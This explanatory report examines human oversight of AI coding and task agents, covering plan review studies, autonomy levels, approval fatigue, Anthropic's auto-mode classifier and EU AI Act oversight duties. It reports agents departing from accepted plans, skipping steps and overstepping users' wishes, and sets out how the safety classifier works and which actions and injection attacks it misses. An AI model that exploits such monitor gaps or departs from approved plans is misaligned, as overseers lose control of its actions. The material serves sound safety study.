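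The timing of the questions may explain part of the gain. According to the blog post, the pair asked 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. A late question may come after the agent has already built on a wrong assumption, although the study did not isolate the effect of timing.

A simulated user always replies at once, never tires of questions and knows everything in the original description. Real users often discover what they want only after seeing some of the work. In SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale Labs, a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and gradually reveals further requirements. The best models solved about 50% of the tasks when they had all the requirements at the start, but only 25% when the requirements emerged gradually. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty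 of revising earlier work, which asking questions at the start would not prevent.

### Reviewing a plan before the work

A plan lets the user correct assumptions the agent would never have asked about. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes changes but edits nothing until the user accepts them.

For the *WAYPOINT* study, Felder and colleagues first interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use such plans. Six skimmed the plans or limited their review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent under five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another said repeated confirmation prompts had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

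The researchers then built Waypoint, an extension for a code editor that makes the agent write its plan in a fixed structure. The plan lists what the agent inspected and what it could not reach. It marks each assumption as backed by the code, taken from a named outside source, due for a later test or unsupported. It also gives the main decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected and the tests that will show whether each phase is complete. Waypoint hides technical detail until the user opens it. The user can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test, then send the plan back for revision or accept it.

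Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The developers stopped once they had accepted a plan for each feature, and agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
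| Comments and requests from participants | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Of these, corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Participants' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

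With Waypoint, participants made more requests about the software and its tests, and fewer about how the plan was laid out. They also felt more in control and better able to judge the plan's assumptions, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. So greater willingness to approve a plan is weak evidence that people understood it better. Similarly, when people reviewed traces, higher confidence did not mean that they caught more errors.

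The study does not show that reviewing a plan prevents faulty software. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, and so did 16 further runs without a plan. The tests did not cover the user interface, so one implementation passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

The clearest benefit is that participants added requirements missing from the original request, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days. The agents followed 42 of the 51 requests that entered the plans and that the researchers could trace. Waypoint's higher share may come partly from its instructions for carrying out the plan, which include recording evidence for each test. The experiment compared complete systems, so it can't separate that effect from the effect of better reviews.

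The value of the extra review time depends on the mistakes it prevents. Waypoint took 9.8 minutes longer than ordinary plan mode. If a mistake in the plan would lose the user 60 minutes, the longer review has to lower the chance of such a mistake by about 16 percentage points to make up for the added time. A reduction that large is plausible for a large feature in unfamiliar code but unlikely for a small fix. Of the 16 participants, 14 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

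### Why people approve poor plans

Reviewing a plausible plan before an agent acts can increase users' misplaced trust. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), cited by Felder and colleagues, found this in an experiment on people who used agents as everyday assistants. Involving users in planning is therefore no safeguard if they can't tell a good plan from one that is clear and detailed but wrong.

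Mistakes in a plan are hard to catch partly because the plan often leaves out the fact that would expose them. One developer in the interviews described a plan that depended on a network connection the company's rules made impossible. The rule was in another team's documentation, and nothing in the plan hinted at it. Others said they mostly checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its proposal would work. A bookkeeper might likewise approve the plan "match each invoice to its order, then pay", which is what the company asked for but doesn't specify how the agent will treat corrected copies of invoices.

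Waypoint's list of assumptions addresses this problem, and its list of sources the agent could not reach shows the reader where to look for missing facts. But the agent writes both lists. It looks for unstated assumptions by rereading its own finished plan, so it may again miss ones it missed while writing the plan.

Approval rates are a poor measure of a plan's quality. In HULA, another system that Felder and colleagues describe, engineers approved 82% of its plans. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may have hardly read them. A poor plan can do harm because the agent treats it as an instruction. A 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, also cited in the *WAYPOINT* paper, examined 16,991 runs by programming agents and found that they solved more problems with good plans but did worse with poor plans than with no plan.

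### When the work departs from the plan

Liu and colleagues also found that agents often departed from the plans they had to follow. In the *WAYPOINT* study, one participant wanted to avoid changing 83 separate places in the code, and the accepted plan put the shared logic in a single module. The agent created the module but used it in only one place, and edited the other places individually across 34 files. In another case, the agent never carried out the plan's final step, a check of the result against every requirement. With Waypoint, one agent used a method that the accepted plan had expressly ruled out.

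Some departures from a plan are reasonable, because an agent can learn things during the work that nobody knew when it wrote the plan. But users may mistake an approved plan for a description of the finished work. One of the developers interviewed hardly reviewed the final code, saying "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before".

A user can more easily check whether an agent departed from the plan if each item links to evidence that the agent carried it out. Waypoint's 16 plans contained 210 tests and other criteria. The agents marked 161 as complete, each with a record such as a command and its output, and left the other 49 for a person to judge. These records are the agents' own account, so an independent program should rerun the tests where it can. Tests alone may miss a change in behaviour, as Sun and colleagues showed with altered code that passed all of a project's existing tests.

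Felder and colleagues recommend that an agent seek approval again when the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change. If the accepted plan described every file as a new charge, and the invoice agent then opened one marked "corrected copy", the agent should stop and tell the bookkeeper before paying. It can do this only if it recognises that the file contradicts the plan.

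## How much should an agent do without approval?

A user who has accepted a plan still has to decide how much of the work the agent may do alone. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default showed an approval prompt before each command or file change.

Designers have four main arrangements to choose from, and they can combine them. The table applies each one to the invoice agent.

| Arrangement | What the bookkeeper does | Main weakness |
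|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Allows each download, lookup, ledger entry and payment | There are too many prompts to read carefully |
| Approval of selected actions | Allows only the payments | An earlier mistake may not show in the prompt |
| Automated check, with the user on call | Answers only when the check keeps blocking the agent | The check misses some harmful actions |
| Review of finished work | Looks through the payments afterwards | The money has gone |

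If the agent downloads, reads, looks up and files each of 60 invoices and then makes 57 payments, a bookkeeper who approves every action has to answer 297 prompts. At ten seconds each, that takes about 50 minutes. Approving only the payments takes less than ten. Either way, the bookkeeper could still miss the six corrected copies, because a prompt to pay one of them looks much like the other 51 payment prompts.

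### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have published scales that rank such arrangements. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- **Operator:** the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise.
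- **Approver:** the agent works alone and turns to the user only for risky actions or when it is stuck.
- **Observer:** the agent needs nothing from the user, who can watch and stop it.

They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. The same model could run at any of the five levels.

The ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles includes an option that the newer scale lacks, in which the machine gives its operator a limited time to veto an action. This option falls between waiting for approval and acting, then reporting. With a veto period, the invoice agent could keep working while the bookkeeper is at lunch. But if nobody looked at a payment before the period ended, the agent would send it.

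Designers usually set approval rules for each kind of action, because a single level of autonomy is rarely right for everything an agent does. For example, a bookkeeper has good reason to approve each transfer before the agent makes it, but little reason to approve the agent's reading an invoice.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Whether an action needs approval depends mostly on how much damage it could do and how easily someone could undo it. Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10 that combines the two. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own computer scores 0, because it is fully reversible. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

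Whether a check has to come before an action depends on how easily the action can be undone. If a wrong edit to a program takes two minutes to undo, the user loses almost nothing by finding it an hour later. A wrong payment takes seconds to cancel before it is sent but, in the earlier example, 200 minutes to recover afterwards. Approval prompts are most useful when a mistake takes much longer to fix after the action than before it.

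OpenAI used this kind of sorting in ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025. OpenAI trained the agent to confirm with the user before any destructive or irreversible action, according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*, the user had to supervise the sending of emails in a "watch mode", and the software blocked bank transfers by default.

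OpenAI's dots, agents announced on 29 September 2026, work in the background for users who may be asleep or in a meeting. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. The user gives it goals and defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists two controls under its rules for taking action: Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Written rules matter more than approval prompts for an agent that runs continuously, because a prompt sent at night either wakes the user or delays the work.

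Setting approval rules by type of action has two weaknesses. First, the same action can be harmless in one place and serious in another. Pushing code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one leaks it, so the software has to check the destination as well as the command. Second, a harmless step can cause a harmful one. When the invoice agent misfiled the corrected copies, the ledger entries did no damage by themselves and were easy to change, so no sensible rule would have required approval for them. The approval request would come at the payment, and it would help only if it showed why the agent treated the bill as new.

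A designer can also change the action instead of adding a prompt. If the invoice agent schedules its payments for the next morning, the bookkeeper can review all 57 in one list and cancel any of them. Similarly, an agent that saves emails as drafts lets its user review them and discard any before they are sent.

### What users do as they gain experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By the time users had reached 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But Blockchain News reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared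 with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.)

The two changes may mean that experienced users have switched from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting when something looks wrong. Users who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users still didn't interrupt in more than nine out of ten turns, and the figures don't show how many of those turns should have been interrupted.

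Part of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caveat from the study that the default settings required approval of each action, so some users may have changed them to suit a preference they already had. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who disliked the agent's work will mostly have stopped using it.

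The agent also limited its own independence. Claude Code asked more clarifying questions on harder tasks, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the agent paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. Very long stretches of work remained unusual. AgentLab's *Anthropic Research* reports that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, was just over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

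### Approval fatigue

When people answer many approval prompts, they may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Researchers and developers call this approval fatigue. Anthropic cited it when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code from 14 August 2026. Auto mode replaces approval prompts with an automated check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

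As with code reviews, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. Their higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove it either. A plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists files, and users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind about what they want. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to include a command that a reader would refuse.

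Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated check on the same commands.

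| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers did worst on the commands that the check missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of 6. The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others to both people and software.

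Testers also became less attentive during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system, which sorts actions into three tiers:

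1. The agent may read and search files without a check, along with anything else the user has specifically allowed. The software suspends allow-rules so broad that they would let any command through.
2. The agent may edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

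The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier with a plausible excuse, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it.

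When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This check would probably not have saved the invoice agent's employer any money. The company had asked the agent to pay what was due, so a payment to a known supplier matches the request. The classifier would not receive the words "corrected copy" because they are in the invoice, which the agent read as the result of an action. This kind of check can stop an agent from going beyond its instructions, but it doesn't check whether the work is correct.

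The classifier also misses some of the actions it is meant to catch. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them, or about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, which did not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

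Anthropic writes that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It recommends the check to people who would otherwise turn permissions off and to people whose approval prompts aren't worth the interruption.

### How far the evidence goes

The company that sells auto mode ran or commissioned all of these comparisons, which is a reason to replicate them. Still, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too wide for chance or small choices in the analysis to explain.

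The test setting is a bigger concern. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward for being right was higher. Developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if they caught five times as many, they would still catch fewer than the automated check.

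The test also measured people as they handled one prompt after another. It doesn't show what they would catch if they saw one prompt a day and knew that it mattered.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

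The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, then at Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. A fair comparison requires assigning users to a mode at random and measuring the rate of serious harm among all sessions.

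Outside testers also looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts in simulated settings, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The result is reassuring about the models but provides little evidence about the check, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Apollo Research tested the check itself by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

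In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, on which Willison would "like to see more independent confirmation", and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded.

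Unlike prompts and classifiers, access limits don't depend on anyone recognising a bad action. If the invoice agent's bank account holds only this month's budget, the agent can't spend more than that, even by mistake or under attack. But the agent can do less, and someone has to decide in advance what access it needs.

### What companies still approve by hand

In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) interviews engineers at three customer companies that combine the arrangements. Anthropic chose the companies, so the interviews show how satisfied users work, not how well auto mode works in general.

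Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four agent sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to review in the morning. Nuro uses overnight runs for tasks with a clear measure of success, such as improving a score on its driving tests, so the agent can check whether an experiment helped. No proposed change takes effect until a person has looked at it.

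The exceptions are mostly actions that could cause harm or are hard to reverse. Zhou reads each review of a colleague's code before the agent sends it. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At the payroll and benefits company Gusto, Chad Kunsman verifies every action by hand when an agent works on live systems, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

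### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

All of these arrangements rely on people still being able to judge the work when it reaches them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers now build agents weakens that ability.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) starts its argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft. In its summary, automating routine work leaves people with the hardest remaining task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it. An operator who used to run a process all day now only watches it, gets little practice, and has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

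Mitchell and colleagues see the same pattern with agents. Users must supervise the agent while doing their own task, which means following its plan, its actions and their possible consequences. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over months, they also do less of the underlying work themselves. A bookkeeper who has not reconciled an invoice by hand for a year may no longer remember which suppliers reissue their bills.

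The paper adds a problem that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, that approval counts as success, and training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval more likely. The paper predicts this loop but does not measure it.

The evidence for the rest is uneven. Anthropic's tester study directly supports the claim that attention falls during a session. Loss of skill takes longer to show, and the best evidence for it comes from other fields. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research finding that cockpit automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills, but steering an aircraft by hand is a different ability from spotting a bad assumption in a ledger. For AI, Mitchell and colleagues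 rely largely on users' own accounts, studies of chatbots and early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Testing the same people before and after a year of supervising agents would provide much stronger evidence.

### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Some measures make the user think before approving. The bookkeeper might have to record their own view of a bill before seeing the agent's classification, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Other measures save the user's attention for the decisions that need it, by defining what the agent may do without asking, letting software check whatever requires no judgement, and grouping related actions for the user to review together.

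Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also choose overseers who know the subject and who don't gain from approving the output. For example, a bookkeeper who has to process a daily quota of invoices has a reason to approve them without looking closely.

Other measures track how carefully people review. If reviewers spend less and less time on each approval while the approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading. Planting errors is a more direct test. The company could add 20 fake duplicates to the month's payments and have software remove them before anything reaches the bank. If the bookkeeper catches 12, the detection rate is about 60%. This rate is d in the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, and it is otherwise hard to know. Because 20 is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere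 from about 39% to 78%.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better. They also note early evidence that users like a system less when it reduces overreliance. A developer who adds friction may therefore lose customers to one who doesn't.

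Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a page. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these are necessary, but argue that no interface gives people rest or practice and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on the approval of inattentive users could make models harder to oversee.

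### Approving each step or being able to intervene

Anthropic's February study led it to a different conclusion. The summary *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) reports that the company urged policymakers to focus on making intervention possible rather than imposing rigid controls. On this view, a person who can follow the work, stop it and redirect it is a better safeguard than one who clicks "approve" hundreds of times.

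The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer approval prompts, and they propose automated checks among other measures. In the tester study, people who had to approve everything stopped very little, which supports both positions.

They differ more over whether people will be able to intervene in time. A user has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the damage is permanent. That is realistic when the agent works slowly, the user is watching and the action can be undone. Users can't be expected to catch a problem in a two-second payment, in one of four parallel sessions or in a run that ends at 5 a.m., so those cases need a limit, a delay or an approval before the action, however good the stop button is. Intervention also takes more skill than approval, because nobody points the user to the decision in question, so any loss of skill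 would harm intervention more.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and grading exams, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that pays a company's invoices would not normally count as high-risk, and neither would most coding agents.

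The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the organisation that uses it. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
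- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The partial exception is remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt from this rule.

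The duty is to provide effective oversight, so putting a person in front of a stop button is not enough. But Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks, including the Act, contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the frameworks require at every decision. A company could provide the required training and stop button and still have reviewers who catch only one dangerous action in twenty by the end of a long session.

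These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. A company that builds or uses such a system should check which dates now apply.
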